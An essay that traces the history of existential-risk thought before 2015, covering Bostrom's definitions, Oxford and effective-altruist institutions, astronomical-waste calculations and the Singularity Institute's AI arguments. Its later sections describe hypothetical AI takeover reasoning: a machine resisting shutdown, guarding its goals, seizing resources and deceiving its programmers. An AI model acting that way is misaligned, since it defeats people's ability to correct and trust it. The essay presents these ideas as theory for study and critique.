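# Existential-risk thinking before 2015: Oxford, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruists

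## The people, institutions and ideas behind the field

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), and over the next dozen years a small network of philosophers, donors and theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) built a field around it. They founded institutes, looked for funders, and disagreed about how much charitable money should go to dangers that sounded so remote. AI was at first one of many dangers they considered, but by the end of the period it had become the leading concern.

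Bostrom reached his definition of existential risk by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member would fare. Victims can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" harm kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

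Under this definition, whether humanity can recover matters more than how many people die. Bostrom did not count a conventional world war, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, or even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as existential risks, because humanity could eventually recover from each. But some outcomes qualify even though people survive. Alongside "bangs", his word for sudden extinction, Bostrom listed "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity"; "shrieks", in which it gets there in a very narrow and undesirable form; and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything we value. Anyone who doubts that people should want to become posthuman will find some of the crunches less regrettable.

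The definition also covers dangers that later turn out to be imaginary. Some builders of the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, but they did not yet know that, so Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk at the time. His list of possible bangs included asteroid impacts and runaway global warming as well as new technologies. He ranked them roughly by probability, mainly to give others a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field) came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

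A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) pointed out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that wars and plagues have done such harm more than once. Baum (2009), reviewing their book, gave the scale as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, though the editors meant those figures as a clear case and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never recover. A hazard such as an engineered virus can therefore fall under one heading or both, depending on how severe the outcome is. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reserved the term "existential risk" for risks that "threaten the entire future of humanity".

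### Forerunners

Organised concern about human survival began with the scientists who had built the atomic bomb. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes a group who stayed in Chicago when colleagues left for the weapons laboratories. In June 1945 they helped produce the Franck report, which foresaw a costly nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Members of the group then started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose cover first carried the Doomsday Clock in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the editor moved it to three minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, maintained communication between the Cold War blocs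 and helped prepare for the test-ban treaty of 1963. These scientists campaigned against a particular weapon and had no general theory of human extinction.

In the early 1980s the theory of nuclear winter offered a more plausible mechanism for human extinction. Burning cities would push soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight, and harvests would fail across the world, even in countries that no bomb had hit. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, connect this research with the 1980 hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs in much the same way. The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the five scientists behind the best-known study, made the argument in magazines before the technical paper came out. He also insisted that the toll of extinction should include the people who would never be born. He calculated that there could be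 some 500 trillion of them if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

Derek Parfit (1984), an Oxford philosopher, turned a similar thought into the comparison for which the field remembers him. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* he set out three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everybody.

Parfit compared peace, a war with survivors and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could cut off almost all of civilised history. He expected classical utilitarians to agree because of the happiness lost. He also expected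 agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

Parfit's comparison works only if the surviving one per cent can rebuild. If they cannot, the death of 99 per cent loses nearly as much as extinction, a case Bostrom later covered with his clause about permanently curtailed potential. Parfit ranked the outcomes only by how bad they would be. Much of the later disagreement was about how likely each one is and what a donor could do about it.

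Most of the founders of the new field also had a background in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. In the 1990s transhumanists found one another online. Bostrom and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, posted his early essays to the Extropians' mailing list, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People who expected nanotechnology, genetic engineering and machine intelligence to transform human life had good reason to ask what would happen if one of these went wrong. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous lines of research. For transhumanists,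 that would have meant also giving up the future they hoped for. Beard and Torres trace the new field to the resulting search for a safe way to develop technologies that seemed both dangerous and necessary.

### The institutions

The network acquired its institutions between 2000 and 2014.

| Founded | Name | Founders | Purpose at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | To hasten smarter-than-human AI; within a few years, to make it safe |
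| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | Nick Bostrom | To study big-picture questions about humanity's future |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, with FHI | A group blog on rationality and the future |
| 2007 | GiveWell | Holden Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld | To find the charities with the best evidence of doing good per dollar |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Yudkowsky | A community blog on reasoning, decision theory and AI |
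| 2009 | Giving What We Can | Toby Ord, William MacAskill | To recruit people who pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities |
| 2011 | GiveWell Labs | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, inside GiveWell | To look for good giving opportunities in any field |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours | MacAskill, Benjamin Todd | To advise people on careers that do the most good |
| 2011 | Centre for Effective Altruism | MacAskill, Ord and colleagues | To house Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours |
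| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | To study extreme risks, especially from new technology |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | To steer powerful technology, AI above all, away from disaster |

The Singularity Institute took its name from the "Singularity", a predicted point at which machine intelligence would make change too fast and too deep for people to foresee. Beard and Torres date its founding to 2005, but Timelines Wiki gives 27 July 2000, and the organisation's own history also gives 2000. In that history, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its name since 2013) acknowledges that it originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute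 turned most of its research to that problem. The two aims overlapped for a time. An early notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, already lists work on both AI that could rewrite and improve itself and "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence with goals that are good for humanity.

FHI started as a three-year project. Bostrom had been at Yale when his 2002 paper appeared. In Oxford he won the support of James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who was endowing research there on the coming century. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls constant pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Global catastrophe was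 a second interest, and Yudkowsky spoke at a conference on it in 2008. AI became a major focus only from about 2010. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's parting statement.

Much of the argument about AI risk first appeared in blog posts, with objections in the comments, where an older field would have used journals. FHI helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts there on reasoning, morality and AI, and LessWrong grew out of them. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, later made Overcoming Bias his personal blog.

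GiveWell came from outside this circle. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had worked at a hedge fund and wanted to know what their own donations achieved. Charities could not tell them, so they began investigating and publishing the results. Their early recommendations went mostly to health programmes in poor countries. GiveWell Labs relaxed the demand for a proven record so that its staff could also consider research, policy and catastrophic risks. It worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and Ough notes that it is now called Coefficient Giving.

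Giving What We Can had a similar interest in cost-effectiveness, but its founders were Oxford philosophers. Ord had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and he later joined FHI's senior staff. The movement became known as "effective altruism" in 2011, when its Oxford organisers needed a name for their new umbrella body. The term means using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. The circle was small. When Sandberg arrived to work at FHI in January 2006, he and Bostrom were both lodgers in Parfit's house, according to Ough.

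The last two organizations to be founded drew in established scientists. Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, had published a book in 2003 on whether humanity would survive the century. Price held a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, and Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, contributed money and had a strong interest in Yudkowsky's arguments.

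### Artificial intelligence around 2010

The AI these people could see at work was narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. In 2011, IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* with software its engineers had built for that kind of question. Other programs filtered spam, ranked search results and transcribed speech, with many mistakes in the transcription. None could hold an open-ended conversation or write a useful program from a description in plain English. Most researchers worked on single tasks and doubted that general intelligence was near. Some avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" because earlier promises had ended in "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up. According to Ough, the latest winter eased in the early 2010s.

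The label "pre-deep-learning", often given to the early arguments, is only roughly right. Deep learning, which trains large, many-layered networks of simple units on great quantities of data, had its breakthrough in 2012, well inside the period. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and made about 15 per cent errors, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. But Bostrom had begun the book that became *Superintelligence* (2014) in 2009, and readers at an Oxford conference had an early manuscript by January 2011, as Sandberg recounts. Its main arguments concerned any machine with goals and far more than human intelligence, however it was built. The advance in image recognition might bring such a machine closer, but it gave the theorists little reason to revise those arguments.

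By then four positions had formed. Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues held that preventing existential catastrophe should come first for anyone who wants to do good, because nearly everything of value may lie in the future. The Singularity Institute argued that AI would determine how the other risks turned out, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity and one with the right goals could deal with the remaining dangers. Karnofsky and GiveWell wanted evidence and a track record before letting the size of the stakes determine where money should go. Scholars of global catastrophe preferred to study many dangers together, from asteroids and pandemics to nuclear war and AI, arguing that these have causes, effects and remedies in common.

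## The Oxford case: preventing existential catastrophe comes first

Bostrom made the Oxford case in three papers. In 2002 he argued that existential risks were probably large and that familiar ways of managing danger would not work on them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how much value humanity could lose. In 2013 he combined the two claims into a rule for anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole, and supported it with a short calculation.

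### Why trial and error cannot work

People have learned to cope with most dangers through experience. Car accidents, epidemics, the Chernobyl disaster and two world wars all left survivors who could change their habits, laws and machines. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or survivors who could not undo the damage. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that humanity therefore has to foresee such catastrophes and pay to prevent them before one has ever happened.

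He doubted that existing instincts and institutions were adequate for preventing existential catastrophe. Evolution and experience have prepared people for dangerous animals and poisonous food, so fear is a poor guide to a threat with no precedent. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. Few countries can provide it alone.

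In 2002 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In one bang, a terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed before it kills. In one crunch, civilisation collapses and the survivors cannot rebuild because their ancestors used up the easily extracted coal, oil and metals. In one shriek, an "upload", a mind copied from a brain to a computer, makes itself more intelligent, surpasses everyone else and arranges the world to suit its own preferences. In one whimper, competition among posthuman beings rewards those who spend nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits, until the things we value have disappeared.

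Some of the policies Bostrom drew from this were mild. Under "differential technological development", governments and researchers would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before new biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with the others. But he also argued that if a state refused to regulate a technology able to destroy the biosphere, and persuasion and pressure failed, other states should be ready to use force preemptively. This is the least comfortable consequence of the argument, because nobody can check the forecast that justifies the attack when there is no chance to learn from error.

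Bostrom thought that putting the probability of an existential catastrophe below 25 per cent "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He reached this figure by judgement, without a calculation, and set no time limit on it. He surveyed particular dangers and added indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of other civilisations, which might mean that most destroy themselves. He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far, since only a species that has survived can look back on its past. Bostrom did not think his case depended on the 25 per cent figure. He wrote that even a probability of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake.

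### Lives lost by delay

*Astronomical Waste* is about the size of those stakes, and it starts from a consideration that seems to favour haste. The energy of stars burning now could support people living good lives, and those lives are lost each year that humanity has not reached the stars.

Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that future people might be minds running on computers. The steps are simple:

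1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros).
2. With advanced technology, the energy of one star could power about 10⁴² computing operations per second, which gives 10⁵⁵ for all of them.
3. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second.
4. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs roughly 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second.

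Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could hold a mind. It assumes that each star supports only ten billion biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and a second's delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. Bostrom put little weight on the exact numbers, but it mattered to him that they stay enormous under any of these assumptions.

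Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of faster technological progress, which they might otherwise think matters most. His reason was that delaying humanity's expansion into space loses only the years of the delay, far less than the loss of all future years if humanity never expands.

Suppose that a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them. Cutting the risk of losing this future by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the total, or ten million years of value, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years in return. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for several billion. The delays that people could actually cause are much shorter. Ten years is one part in a hundred million of a billion years, so reducing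 the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would make up for a decade's delay. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but later writers usually mean the value lost by never expanding, as the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry points out.

### Maxipok and the calculation of 2013

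Bostrom proposed a practical rule, Maxipok, in 2002 and gave it a central place in the 2013 paper. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. Maximin, by contrast, is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever people do, so the worst case is always extinction. Bostrom joked that under maximin everyone should therefore start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

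He offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He meant it to stop altruists from spreading their efforts over projects that feel good but achieve less. The rule also simplifies by treating all acceptable futures alike, which is reasonable only if they differ in value much less from one another than from a catastrophe.

The 2013 calculation leaves out space travel and computer minds. Bostrom used Parfit's estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and assumed that it could sustain at least a billion people throughout. A population of a billion over a billion years gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

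Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point reduces the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸). If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the expected value of that reduction is a hundred million (10⁸) lives, which Bostrom described as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

The multiplication is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on its inputs. The table applies the same reduction to four estimates of what is at stake. The first counts only the six billion people alive in 2003. The second assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, which gives humanity an expected future of about 10,000 years. The last two are from the 2013 paper.

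| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected gain from cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive in 2003 | 6 × 10⁹ | 60 lives |
| A billion people on Earth, with a 1 per cent risk every century | about 10¹¹ | about 1,000 lives |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
| Computer-based minds across the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives |

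The second row shows why the argument depends on humanity becoming very safe once it is through the present danger. Otherwise, a future of a billion years is not at stake today. Bostrom did think of the danger as temporary, and the abstract of his 2002 paper says humankind may be nearing "a critical phase in its career". If he was wrong, and each century is about as dangerous as the last, the gain falls from a hundred million lives to a thousand. Saving a thousand lives might still justify the cost of reducing the risk, but it would no longer outweigh every other good cause.

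The last row is even harder to use, because almost any probability multiplied by 10⁵² gives a huge number. This can lead to Pascal's mugging, the problem that a promise of enormous value can dominate a decision however unlikely it is. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked in Oxford, defended the underlying claim about the far future at greater length in his 2013 thesis.

### Do merely possible people count?

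Nearly all the lives in these sums belong to people who do not exist yet and never will if humanity dies out. One can object that such people have no claims on us, because someone who is never born does not suffer from it. On this "person-affecting" view, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills.

In 2003 Bostrom considered the person-affecting view and conceded that it would not automatically put existential risk first. Sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a terrible loss, but one he placed in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held the view would have to work out case by case where their effort would do most good.

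Bostrom then tried to show that most of his argument still held. Some people now alive might live to see the settlement of space if medicine found a way to halt ageing. Given how often technological forecasts fail, he thought it rash to put the chance below 1 per cent. Those people might live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, and even a 1 per cent chance of so much could outweigh everything else in a present person's prospects. This reply is weaker than the original argument because it depends on a speculative technology and assumes that a person's well-being keeps growing with more years and more resources. Bostrom said it was "not obvious" whether it does.

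The person-affecting view also changes the practical advice, because speed matters again if people alive today have to survive until ageing is curable. About 150,000 people died each day when Bostrom wrote, or roughly 550 million in a decade, which was 9 per cent of the world's population. If delaying the cure by ten years would deprive those people of a chance at a vastly longer life, a person-affecting utilitarian might accept several percentage points of extra extinction risk to avoid the delay. A utilitarian who counts future people would accept about a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom didn't use these numbers, but he argued that person-affecting utilitarians have to balance death from old age against death in a catastrophe, while utilitarians who count future people should always choose safety.

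Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* by attacking the person-affecting view itself. Suppose a society decides to use up its natural resources, and people two or three centuries later live much worse as a result. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so none of these later people would have existed if the society had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has harmed none of them. Most of us still think there is a strong objection to the policy, and Parfit concluded from this that morality cannot be only a matter of harm to particular people.

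This example weakens the objection, but it shows only that we have reason to care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom's sum also assumes that a world is better because it has more happy people in it, which the example does not prove. Parfit himself was troubled by simply adding up well-being, because it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion and admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it without other faults.

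The figure of a hundred million lives and the claim that safety always outranks speed both depend on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, or on something close to it. Bostrom argued that well-being could include friendship, character and beauty as well as pleasure, provided that one person's good life did not count for less because many others also had one. He also thought the conclusion could hold with some discounting of future goods, but in practice it cannot hold with much. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a billion years of steady value count for about as much as a single century does without discounting.

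Other reasons to care about extinction don't depend on such a sum. The deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to work on a risk that is large and cheap to reduce. Parfit had pointed to the loss of future science, art and moral progress. In 2013 Bostrom added a duty to pass on what earlier generations had built. He also argued that, because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should preserve humanity's ability to find out and act on the answer. These reasons can make extinction a very serious concern, but they don't establish how much reducing the risk is worth compared with fighting malaria or poverty. Donors need that comparison if they are to use Maxipok to decide where their next dollar should go.

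Some people reject even the premise that early human extinction would be bad. Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that those who give the relief of suffering strong priority over happiness may reject it. Others reject it because of the harm humans do to animals. Both groups could still fear a permanent worldwide tyranny, which is also an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

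### From lost potential to lost expected value

The 2013 paper renamed all four classes of catastrophe. Bangs became human extinction and crunches became permanent stagnation. Shrieks became flawed realisation, in which humanity develops its powers but uses them in a way that permanently wastes most of their promise. Whimpers became subsequent ruination, in which a promising start later goes permanently wrong. The paper also replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity" as the dividing line. Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels.

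Under this definition, humanity could live in peace on Earth for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if it never got near that level of technology. The reasoning follows from *Astronomical Waste*. If the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars and we use only one, we get one ten-trillionth of what we might have had. Measured against that potential, the difference between a billion peaceful years and extinction next week is negligible. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the measure. Bostrom regarded technological maturity as a condition for reaching most of what could be valuable, and did not treat technology as valuable in itself. But someone who sees nothing tragic in a modest and lasting human future will not agree that stagnation belongs in the same class as extinction.

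Critics have attacked the definition from two sides. Beard and Torres say the field's first wave was built on an explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian" worldview, which would explain why a failure to develop technology counted as a disaster. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar far too high and so put planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that calling a catastrophe endurable did not make it acceptable. But he also called the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, which understandably gave offence.

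Within Oxford the objection was more technical. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and makes rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption, although nearly everything had been lost long before. Bostrom's definition handles this case well because it counts the destruction of humanity's potential, which happened when the regime took power.

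They then changed the example to give humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out exactly the kind of event people want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, a supposedly permanent loss turns out to have been temporary. They argued that this problem arises because a civilisation's potential is a matter of degree. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

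Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and freedom was certain before the takeover. If the chance of escape afterwards is 5 per cent, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5 and is a catastrophe whatever happens next. If the regime later closes off the last way out, that is another catastrophe, because it destroys the remaining value. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a jump like this an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been one. They called the chance of such a jump "existential hope".

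Under the new definition, a catastrophe can be a matter of degree and need not be irreversible. The definition also raised the question of whose probabilities to use. Greaves considers a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. When the public learns this, it expects a much worse future, and on one reading of the definition the discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe, though it changed only what people knew. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had specified objective probabilities, which do not shift when people receive bad news. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the objective probability of the actual future has always been 100 per cent, and no event could lower the future's expected value. Greaves suggests, without claiming to settle the matter, using the kind of chance we mean when we say that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, even if physics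 determines how it lands.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought such cases would rarely matter in practice, since the competing definitions usually agree. They advised people to say "extinction risk" when that was what they meant, because everyone would understand the term.

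## The Singularity Institute's case: AI is the risk that decides the others

Maxipok is a rule for altruists to prevent existential catastrophe, but it doesn't specify which catastrophe to work on. The Singularity Institute wanted nearly all the effort to go to AI. It made its case most fully in two papers. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the first, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, as a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, and his colleague Anna Salamon wrote the second, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). That paper developed an argument that Salamon and Oxford's Bostrom had outlined in an abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011).

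### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about superintelligence. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled assuming in his youth that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right, if anything was, and do it. On that view, nobody had to make a superintelligence safe, and delaying it only meant more deaths from disease and old age. He still largely believed this when he helped found the institute in 2000.

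Yudkowsky originally assumed that there was an objective right and wrong for a machine to discover. He first added safety to his plans as insurance in case there wasn't, since the machine would then need some other guide. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether a machine mind would help or harm the world, and described a design meant to make it benevolent. Over the next two years he gave up the original assumption altogether.

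Yudkowsky later said that he changed his mind because he had stopped thinking of an AI as something like a person, with a conscience that might overrule a bad instruction. He now thought of it as an "optimisation process", meaning anything that steers the world towards a small set of outcomes. Natural selection is one, since it produced eyes and wings without a mind. Such a process has no conscience to correct it if its designers get the goal wrong. He concluded that his earlier plan could have killed everyone if he had been able to carry it out.

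No experiment or accident prompted this change, and the theory that followed stayed unsettled for years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that the text would be valid until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He added that the insight had taken two days. When his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* was ready, he asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*.

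### What intelligence does

The argument starts with how intelligence gave humans an advantage over other animals. Humans had no remarkable claws, teeth or armour, but they overcame lions and wolves by inventing weapons that nobody watching the early savannah would have predicted. On a scale from amoeba to human, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. Yudkowsky complained that people instead think of intelligence as the gap between a professor and an ordinary person, and then object that clever people often lose to people with money or guns. He replied that only humans use money or run companies at all. Persuasion and strategy also come from the brain, so it would be a mistake to picture a superintelligence as a brilliant mathematician with no grasp of people.

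The comparison leaves out that much of our power comes from what millions of people have learned and passed on. A single human raised without language or tools is no match for a lion. A new machine would also have to draw on that accumulated knowledge, though it could presumably read most of it.

The human brain is also far from the physical limit on speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Yudkowsky saw no physical barrier to a brain that computes a million times faster. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would also need fast tools to act in the world. He imagined it working out how proteins fold, ordering custom-made molecules from laboratories by post, and using them to build ever smaller and faster machinery, all within about a week. He admitted that he had made this scenario up. It rests on the large assumption that thought can replace most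 of the trial and error of laboratory work.

### Almost any goal will do

A very capable machine whose only goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could be dangerous, even though the goal sounds harmless. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it. Bostrom's 2002 paper already described a similar machine, which solves a mathematical problem by turning the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

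Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a mind that clever need not see that the answer isn't worth a planet. He named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will be moved to act on it. Bostrom replied that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths in that way.

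In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, defended the orthogonality thesis by arguing that its opponents would have to believe that, for some goals, nobody could ever build an efficient superintelligence to pursue them, even if a whole society spent a million years trying. That is hard to believe of a goal like proving the Riemann hypothesis. However, the thesis only concerns which machines are possible, and engineers will not pick goals at random. It matters to the argument because it undercuts a reassuring belief Yudkowsky once held, that intelligence would correct a badly chosen goal by itself.

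The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot, if sufficiently advanced, would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He listed five such intermediate goals, which apply to the Riemann machine as follows.

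| Intermediate goal | How it helps to settle the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Staying in operation | If someone switches the machine off, it finds no proof |
| Keeping the same final goal | With a new goal, the machine would stop working on the problem |
| Becoming more intelligent | A better mathematician is more likely to find the answer |
| Improving technology | Better computers do more calculation with the same matter |
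| Acquiring resources | More matter and energy allow more computers |

None of this requires hatred, fear or ambition. The program ranks its options by how likely they are to settle the hypothesis, and taking control of the power grid ranks near the top. People are in danger because they might interfere, and because their bodies and farmland are made of matter the program could use. A discussion on Econlib, an economics website, adds deception to the list, since a machine that persuades its programmers it is friendly keeps working for longer.

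Finding a proof might not end the danger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a machine would never be completely certain it had succeeded. If finding a proof were its only goal, it could keep using resources to check the proof and to verify those checks.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies, and Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, for example. The machine's abilities also matter. A weak program cannot take over a power grid, and a moderately strong one might do better by renting computers than by stealing them. The conclusion is alarming only for a machine that can plan across the whole world and expects to win any fight with its makers.

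### Must a machine maximise anything?

The table also assumes a machine that has one fixed goal and always does whatever serves it best. Decision theorists describe such a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number, or utility, to every possible outcome. The ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Few real systems resemble this. A spam filter sorts messages and does not plan. People have goals that conflict and change, and they often stop when a result is good enough. If advanced AI resembled spam filters or people in these ways, the argument would be much weaker.

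Omohundro answered that a machine able to improve itself would come to resemble the ideal. Suppose it would pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A. It could repeat these trades for ever, paying each time and gaining nothing. When it inspected its own code, it would find the waste and remove the inconsistency. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

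But a machine has a reason to remove waste only if it already chooses its actions for their overall results, and the objection is that it doesn't. The theorem also doesn't restrict the content of the utility function. A machine could give the highest score to outcomes in which it had obeyed its last instruction and stopped. Its preferences would be consistent, and it would have little reason to take over the solar system.

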